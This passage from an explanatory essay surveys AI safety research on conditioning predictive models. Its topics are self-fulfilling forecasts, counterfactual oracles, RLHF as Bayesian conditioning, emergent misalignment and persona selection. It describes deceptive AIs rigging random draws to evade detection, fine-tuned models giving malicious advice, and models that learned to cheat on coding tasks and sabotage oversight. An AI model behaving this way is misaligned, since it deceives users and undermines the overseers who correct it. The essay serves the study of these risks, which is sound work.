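Making the world easier to predict helps both predictors equally, so neither gains from it. Suppose the manager believes the more favourable forecast for each project. If one predictor gives project A 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, the manager still picks A. The dishonest predictor then has an expected score of −0.22 and the honest one +0.22.

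The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and it covers equilibria, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own answers. In every equilibrium, the manager picks the project he would choose if he knew the true probabilities, and all predictors report honestly on that project. Hudson also proves that only this kind of zero-sum scoring works if the rules don't favor particular actions, outcomes or predictors, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

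Predictors have less reason to be honest about projects the manager doesn't pick, since nobody observes their outcomes. Choosing at random among the acceptable projects gives predictors a reason to be honest, and the manager never has to risk a disastrous project. The options also need enough detail. If a professor asks only which restaurant to choose, a predictor can still influence what he orders there. Describing every detail makes the list of options enormous, but Hudson shows that a search can halve the list at each step.

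In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained small networks in a way that rewarded them for influencing which action was chosen. Under ordinary scoring, their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off. Under competitive scoring, accuracy and benefit both kept improving. Hudson's proposed next step is to use more realistic environments.

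This method suits decisions whose results people can observe. It doesn't score predictions about an imaginary world, and asking for a research paper isn't choosing from a list of actions. It could help users decide which of several research plans to actually carry out.

### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

An older proposal keeps a single predictor but has it predict a world where its answer has no effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a counterfactual oracle, because it chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it. (They also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits how much information an answer can carry.)

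In the training procedure that Hudson and Treutlein describe, developers hide a small random share of the oracle's answers until the outcomes are known, and update the oracle only on those. A hidden forecast can't cause a bank run, so predicting 99% no longer improves the score. The oracle would instead predict 2% for the first bank and 30% for the second.

Publishing the second forecast raises the real probability to 36%, so the forecast is inaccurate once people read it. Users sometimes want such a forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks, where a useful warning prevents the harm it predicts. The paper also describes a variant in which erasure happens only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

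Users of a generative model might try to get the same effect with a prompt in which people ignore the model's output. But people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that a deceptive AI has taken over. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a true random number generator, which nobody can influence, produces a certain result. Users can then condition on that result, and the commitment gives people an ordinary reason to ignore the output.

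The prompt can show only that the draw appeared to be random. Suppose the draw hides one answer in 100, and the model gives a 1% prior probability that a deceptive AI already exists. If the AI can't affect the draw, conditioning on a hidden answer leaves that probability at 1%. If the AI would certainly rig the draw, the probability rises to 50%. If it would succeed in rigging one draw in ten, the probability is about 10%. Hiding half of all answers would keep the probability at or below 2%, but people would then have to ignore half the answers they requested. An unlikely draw could also raise the probability the model gives to a simulation, or make the people in the predicted world suspect one.

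The training procedure can also fail to exclude the model's influence, because people who want a hidden answer may ask the question again in different words. If they read the new answer and act on it, the model still affects the outcome.

### Why excluding deceptive AI is not enough

The loop can return even when no AI is deceptive. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts of a bank run from separate counterfactual oracles, and depositors panic if either forecast is 30% or above. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people still read the other newspaper's. If the first oracle announces 99%, a run is 99% likely even if nobody reads the second oracle's forecast, so the second should also announce 99%. If both announce 2%, both are also correct. Hudson and Treutlein describe the same interaction between oracles at OpenAI and DeepMind that predict semiconductor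 prices.

Having the oracle predict a world where it doesn't exist may not help, since people who want an answer could build another oracle. A commenter on the post suggested having it predict a world where nobody can ever read any oracle's predictions, as if by a law of nature. People would then have no reason to build another one, but a generative model would have to be conditioned on a very improbable world.

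Hudson and Treutlein also consider replacing the oracle in the predicted world with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. The real oracle would predict how people react to the simple one, which cuts off the recursion. But the result depends on which probabilities the simple oracle gives. At the first bank, a run has a 2% chance if the simple oracle announces 25%, and a 99% chance if it announces 35%.

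Simulated users can create the loop too. A model that predicts the next five years of alignment research would probably predict researchers who query generative models, since researchers already plan to do so. It would then have to predict what a model like itself would tell them, which depends on how they would respond. Hiding the output from real people doesn't break this loop, because the loop is entirely within the predicted world.

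Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users probably need to condition on a world with no powerful AI systems, which is stricter than excluding only deceptive AI. Suppose the model assigns a 10% probability to a future with deceptive AI, 70% to one with only harmless powerful AI, and 20% to one with no powerful AI. Excluding deceptive AI leaves 90% of the probability, while excluding all powerful AI leaves only 20%. If a deceptive AI that already exists could make the condition appear to be met, then a less probable condition makes it more likely that the AI has done so.

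Asking only about the past could break the direct loop, because a prediction made now can't change earlier events. This works only if the model knows it isn't in the past. But the model might still treat its own output as evidence of what similar models in the predicted world would say, and look for predictions that would be self-fulfilling for all of them. Hubinger and colleagues see this possibility as another reason to exclude every powerful AI from that world. Hudson and Treutlein note that a world without powerful AI could still produce useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying AI in ours.

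### Consequence-blindness

A more direct solution would be a predictor that never considers the effects of its own output. Hudson and Treutlein call this consequence-blindness. Such a predictor treats the rest of the world as fixed when it chooses a prediction, so it has no incentive to influence events.

A counterfactual oracle doesn't necessarily have this property. Hudson and Treutlein compare it to someone asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about an imaginary world, but the person may choose an answer to impress real friends. Similarly, an oracle could distort its predictions about a counterfactual world to influence which questions people ask it next.

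Hubinger and colleagues require their predictors to be myopic, which prevents a model from sacrificing accuracy now to make later predictions easier. Myopia doesn't prevent a model from causing a bank run by announcing a 99% chance of one, because the run makes that same forecast more accurate. To be consequence-blind, a model would also have to ignore how other AI systems respond to its predictions and what its output implies about similar models.

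Developers could give the model a decision rule called lonely causal decision theory, which treats other agents' behaviour as unaffected by the model's output. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to control which rule a model learns. Developers could instead try to keep the model from knowing that it exists or that people read its answers. Hudson and Treutlein expect this to be hard, since a model might work it out from the simple fact that machines can make predictions.

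They wrote that consequence-blindness was unlikely to arise by default and that they didn't know how to train for it. Hudson later tried a partial version of such training in toy experiments, taking networks that had already learned to influence the user's choice and training them further without counting the effect of their predictions on that choice. This is similar to training on historical data. The further training reduced the influence, but competitive scoring with two different predictions from the same network reduced it faster and further.

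None of these studies trained a capable language model to be consequence-blind. Such a model would also be hard to recognise from its performance on historical data, because a model that would exploit its influence can make the same predictions on that data.

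## Whether trained models still behave as predictors

Conditioning needs a model that predicts. The models people use in 2026 began as predictors of text, but developers then trained them to hold conversations, follow instructions and carry out tasks, and after this training they may no longer be predictors at all. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns which answers they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

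### A conditioned predictor or an agent

The more hopeful view, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, is that the model is still a predictor after RLHF, and the training only selects a condition for it, such as "the next answer comes from somebody helpful". The rival view is that training turns the predictor into an agent that chooses its outputs to get a high reward or advance some other goal.

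A predictor and an agent could give identical answers throughout training, but they call for different safety measures. If the trained model is still a predictor, developers can try to work out which world it is predicting and choose a reward that selects a safer one. The dangers of improbable conditions and predicted AIs still apply, and so do the remedies. If the model is an agent, changing the condition only changes the circumstances in which it pursues its goal. A prompt about a world without AI wouldn't make it predict human research, because the agent would only learn from the prompt what its users hope to read.

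Hubinger and colleagues thought the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and described two ways it could fail. First, a pre-trained model needs some machinery for planning in order to predict people who plan. If training rewards only one helpful character, the model might keep that machinery, discard the rest of the prediction and use planning to produce its outputs directly. Second, a fine-tuned model has to store its condition in its parameters instead of receiving it from a prompt. Storing a complicated condition might take more space than storing a simple goal and working out, case by case, what earns a reward.

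Mixing ordinary pre-training text into RLHF might prevent the first failure, because the model would still have to predict everything else. Hubinger and colleagues add that if the hypothesis is false, every project that uses RLHF has a problem, since there would be little reason to expect the training to avoid producing deceptive models.

### A reward as evidence

The main theoretical support comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for departing from the original model, so that training maximises

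average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

Here the KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the original, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. With one, the best solution is

new probability of x = original probability of x × exp(reward of x / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and exp(reward/β) is the likelihood of the evidence.

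Suppose the original model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. A earns a reward of 0, B earns 1, and β is 0.5. The exponential is 1 for A and about 7.39 for B, and multiplying these by the original probabilities gives 0.9 and 0.739. Dividing each product by their sum gives about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. This mixture scores 0.25 on the penalised objective. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.1, and always answering B would score −0.15, because the penalty would exceed the reward.

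A filter could produce the same mixture without training. It would draw answers from the original model, keep every B, and keep each A with probability exp(−2), or 13.5%. The share of answers it keeps is the natural probability of the condition that the reward imposes.

| β | New probability of B | Share of original answers kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 12% |
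| 0.1 | 99.96% | 10% |

As β shrinks, the reward approaches the plain condition "the answer is B", which has a natural probability of 10%. If the rewarded text had a natural probability of one in a billion, the same training would amount to a one-in-a-billion condition, with the simulation risk that such a condition carries. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend bounded rewards, which limit how far the model can move. They also suggest having people estimate the probability that an output has the desired property and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. When β is 1, the exponential turns the logarithm back into the estimated probability, so the reward has a clear meaning as evidence.

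*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for sequences of steps by an agent, so the theorem also covers models that act over many steps, as long as the penalty applies to the whole sequence.

### Where training departs from the theorem

The formula describes the best possible solution, and real training may stop well short of it. Developers may also leave out the explicit penalty and instead stop training once the model has moved a certain distance. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that, at a given distance, an explicit penalty yielded more reward from the reward model but no more of what people actually wanted. Hubinger and colleagues took this as a hint that either method may be enough, although the proof covers only the explicit penalty.

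Fine-tuned models also tend towards mode collapse, settling on one kind of answer and neglecting others that would score equally well. At the optimum, which is the Bayesian solution, two answers with the same reward should keep their original ratio of probabilities, so mode collapse is direct evidence that training hasn't reached that solution. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account also doesn't explain why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The reward model only approximates human preferences, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors.

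Even if practice matched the theory more closely, we still wouldn't know whether trained models behave as predictors, because the theorem covers the probabilities of outputs and not the process that produces them. An agent that had worked out which answers its trainers expected could give those answers with exactly those probabilities, then behave differently when the situation changed.

### One reward, many conditions

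Even if the hypothesis is true and RLHF selects a condition, developers still have to find out which one. A reward for images of cats corresponds closely to the condition that the camera shows a cat. But a reward for beautiful images could select a more beautiful world, or one where a flatterer has chosen pictures to please the person giving the ratings. Similarly, rewarding cheerful text could lead a model to predict a world where people help each other, or one where they don't dare to complain.

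For a helpful assistant, the candidates include "this is a very helpful AI", "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" and "the following text is helpful". All three fit the ratings equally well, so more ratings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, just as more tests of ability couldn't distinguish the honest Alice from the deceptive one.

Developers train ordinary assistants to present themselves as AI systems, so if these assistants are conditioned predictors, they are predicting an AI. This is a further problem for the method, because Hubinger and colleagues wanted predictions of humans. But a model that accurately predicts a helpful human will falsely claim to be human when asked. They suggest having a second model rewrite the answers as if an AI had written them, or predicting humans who pretend to be AIs. They concede that such conditions may be strange enough to make a real AI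 author more likely.

### Is prediction too simple a goal to fake?

A model might be deceptive even before fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues think this is relatively unlikely, mainly because prediction is a simple goal. They assume that training favours solutions that need little extra description once a model understands the world. Human preferences take a long description, so when a model is trained to satisfy them, deception could be the simpler solution, because a deceptive agent can store a short goal of its own and infer from its situation what its trainers want to see. Prediction adds only a short instruction to output the most likely next token to the understanding of the world that every capable model needs anyway, so a deceptive agent has no clear advantage in simplicity.

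Hubinger and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. A predictor also has to represent its data source, and the simplest representation would include simulations among the possible sources, which leads to anthropic capture. A rule excluding simulations makes the predictor's description longer. A deceptive agent doesn't need this rule, because it can adopt whichever interpretation of the data source gives it the most power. But it does need a way to measure progress toward its goal, such as counting the world's paperclips. The argument therefore depends on whether the rule or the measure has the shorter description, and nobody has measured the length of either. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping data collection as simple as possible to help the honest predictor.

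In a later online exchange with Hubinger, a critic rejected the simplicity argument. The critic asked why "the data was collected in exactly this way" should be easier to learn than "the answers were rated in exactly this way", and doubted that models would form such precise targets before they were far beyond human ability. The critic found two of the paper's other arguments more plausible. Predicting text gives a model only a weak incentive to understand its own situation and doesn't directly reward long-term planning, and a deceptive agent needs both abilities.

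They also argued about how likely pre-training or light fine-tuning was to produce a coherent deceptive agent. Hubinger recalled having put the probability at about 1%. The critic pointed to an earlier estimate of 30% for deceptive language models, which Hubinger said was meant to include heavier training that breaks the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. He then agreed that 1% was probably too low and raised it to 5%, within the 5–10% range he had given in a talk. The critic also tentatively suggested 5%, but for the case in which pre-training alone produces systems that can replace all human experts. The two were fairly close on the risk from pre-training and disagreed more about the reasons for it.

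The critic's two preferred arguments don't carry over easily to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for understanding its situation, and a model that predicts people already has machinery for long-term planning that training could repurpose. Conditioning also makes deception harder to catch, because nobody can check predictions about imaginary worlds.

Even an honest predictor could cause trouble through its internal calculations, because it might search for an algorithm to help with a difficult prediction and run one that is misaligned. An aligned agent would have a reason to avoid running such an algorithm, but a pure predictor takes only accuracy into account.

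### Narrow training that changes a whole character

Experiments since 2025 have tested how far fine-tuning behaves like conditioning. Betley and colleagues discovered that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), followed up this discovery.

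Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with bad answers in health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. After training on bad car advice, one model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Training on matching sets of good advice didn't cause misalignment.

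Reinforcement learning could also cause this broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score, which provides much less information than a set of examples. It still became misaligned well beyond the subject of its training, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that training may draw on something already present in the model.

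To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data and compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning. Of the 2.1 million features, they identified the ten with the strongest influence on misalignment. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

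Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four openly available models. They trained each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one subject, then asked it each of eight open-ended questions 30 times. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after training in each subject.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Security |
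| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

After training on good advice, no model gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time. In Gemma 3, strengthening a single feature associated with "uncensored" or "evil" assistants produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, without any training on bad advice. Only a fifth of the features the researchers selected had such an effect, but random features almost never did.

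Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, which suggests that the models learned the features from text about such characters. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. One possible reason is that harmful answers in a conversation are evidence about the assistant in a way that stories about villains aren't. The model-written phrasing may also matter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

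Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. If the model had weighed its training examples as independent evidence, 200 harmless examples would not have outweighed 6,000 insecure ones so easily. The reversal looks more like switching between characters the model already has than like an exact Bayesian update.

### The persona selection model

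Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generalise from these findings in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". They credit earlier writers, including Hubinger and colleagues, with the underlying idea.

According to this account, a training example teaches the model what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code without being asked is probably not a conscientious assistant, so a model trained on such code gives more weight to malicious characters. The same reasoning also explains stranger results. A model trained to use archaic bird names also claimed that the United States had 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on text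 saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. It responded in German when told to be Pangolin, although its training contained no examples of this.

Several studies support the claim that the characters come from pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early versions of OLMo-3 and found that they still steered the model after all its later training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotional content as accurately in pre-trained models as in their fine-tuned versions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

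These studies show that later training reuses what pre-training built. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis requires this reuse, but the reuse isn't enough to establish it. Hubinger and colleagues feared that training could repurpose a model's planning machinery to make an agent, and such an agent would also contain the concepts and character traits from pre-training.

Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities for what produces the Assistant's behavior. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent playing the Assistant as a role. In between is a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. For example, suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could teach it to switch to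 Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then mislead its users although neither character lies, so examining each character for dishonesty wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Evidence that something besides prediction remains

In an experiment directly relevant to conditioning, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a probability exercise the Assistant likes, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. The pre-trained model it came from usually gave each side a probability of about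 50%.

A good predictor should assign a 50% chance to each outcome of a coin toss, so fine-tuning had biased these predictions in a particular direction. A user who asked such a model for the history of an imaginary world might similarly get one in which events go the way the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, which could happen without a hidden agent. Even harmless leakage would matter to someone who wants an accurate prediction.

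Marks and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models avoid some extremely harmful content even when nobody has addressed the Assistant. A small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, appears only after fine-tuning. They conclude that treating fine-tuning as pure conditioning is somewhat too strong. But Claude Opus 4.6 usually continues text outside a conversation much as a pre-trained model would. When they gave it a request for a poem about cats with no conversation around it, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

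Long reinforcement learning could further weaken the link to human text. Networks that begin with random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games, so their skill can't come from predicting people. Language models start from human text, but they may also learn new things through rewards. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting studies. In one, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training data. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

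Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The models didn't become malicious in general, but they deceived people more and were more willing to sabotage oversight. That pattern doesn't fit a fictional villain well. Marks and colleagues expect more of such training to leave more room for goals that belong to no character. They have the impression that the persona account didn't become less useful during 2025, when this training grew substantially, but they don't offer a measurement.

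### Labelling bad data

If fine-tuning works at least partly like conditioning, developers can change what a model learns from bad data by changing the data's context. In inoculation prompting, which is based on this idea, developers train on the same insecure code but rewrite each request to ask explicitly for insecure code. Marks and colleagues report that the resulting model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Writing flawed code on request is consistent with a helpful character, so the examples are no longer evidence of malice.

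Developers could also have people rate every text in the training data and put each rating in front of its text. A user would then ask for good text by starting the prompt with a high rating. This is return-conditioned learning applied to text. It has the same problem with lucky successes, but it keeps the model's task close to prediction. A user can also request a rating that people often achieve, instead of the highest possible one, which leaves less room for text that exploits the raters' mistakes. However, performance tends to suffer because learning the whole range of text is harder than learning to produce one kind.

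*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) labels good behaviour. It fine-tunes models on answers that express a character defined by a written constitution, and tags each answer with whichever of the constitution's 35 articles apply. Models with ordinary, filtered and persona-based pre-training all receive the same fine-tuning, so any difference between them must come from pre-training.

All of these techniques treat a model as drawing inferences from its data, but they are meant to produce a better assistant, not a forecast of what human researchers would write.

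### Competing with AI agents

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues could argue that their method would require little extra computing power and sacrifice little ability, because pre-training used most of the computing power and seemed to provide most of the ability, while fine-tuning mainly brought out abilities the model already had. If RLHF was a form of conditioning, developers would only need to choose their conditions more carefully; otherwise, they would have to stop using it or change it substantially.

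That second possibility has become less attractive as companies have put more effort into later training. A laboratory could still apply the method to a pre-trained model if it keeps a copy from before fine-tuning. In the coin experiment, the pre-trained model was the better predictor. But the laboratory would lose whatever the later training had added, including the ability to work through long tasks.

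Laboratories now get alignment research directly from AI agents, a practice that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues wrote about in August 2026. An agent with access to a computer can run an experiment and revise its plan when the result is surprising, whereas a model that predicts a human researcher can only predict the result. Hubinger and colleagues argued that predicted humans can plan as well as agents do, at least below the highest human level of ability, but their method rules out turning the model into an agent. The method also uses some of the model's capacity to predict details of wording and formatting that don't affect the quality of the research. They thought a prompt that fixed the style could free some of that capacity.

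In an online discussion with Rubi Hudson, one critic argued that conditioning would be worse than ordinary fine-tuning even on safety. If a model with full fine-tuning could make safety research ten times faster, a laboratory that used only conditioning might have to wait for a much larger and more dangerous model to get the same benefit. The critic also thought that the method's advantage depends on understanding exactly which condition a prompt imposes. Users who try prompts until the output looks good are selecting for approval, much as reinforcement learning does, without knowing what they have selected. And a model that recognises the text as an AI's might predict a weak AI, lowering the quality of its work to the level of GPT-3.5.

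Hudson mostly agreed about existing models. He argued for continuing the work because much larger models are coming whether or not anyone uses them for conditioning. Powerful predictors, whatever people use them for, will raise problems that are hard to see in present systems, such as manipulated observations and predictions that affect their own outcomes. RLHF may also become riskier as models become more capable of deception. If researchers had solved the problems of prediction by then, people would have another way to use powerful models to reduce AI risks.

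The critic saw value in a narrower use of the idea. If models still generalise somewhat like conditioned predictors after reinforcement learning, developers can adjust their training to account for this. Inoculation prompting already does so, and it works on the assistants and agents that companies are building anyway.
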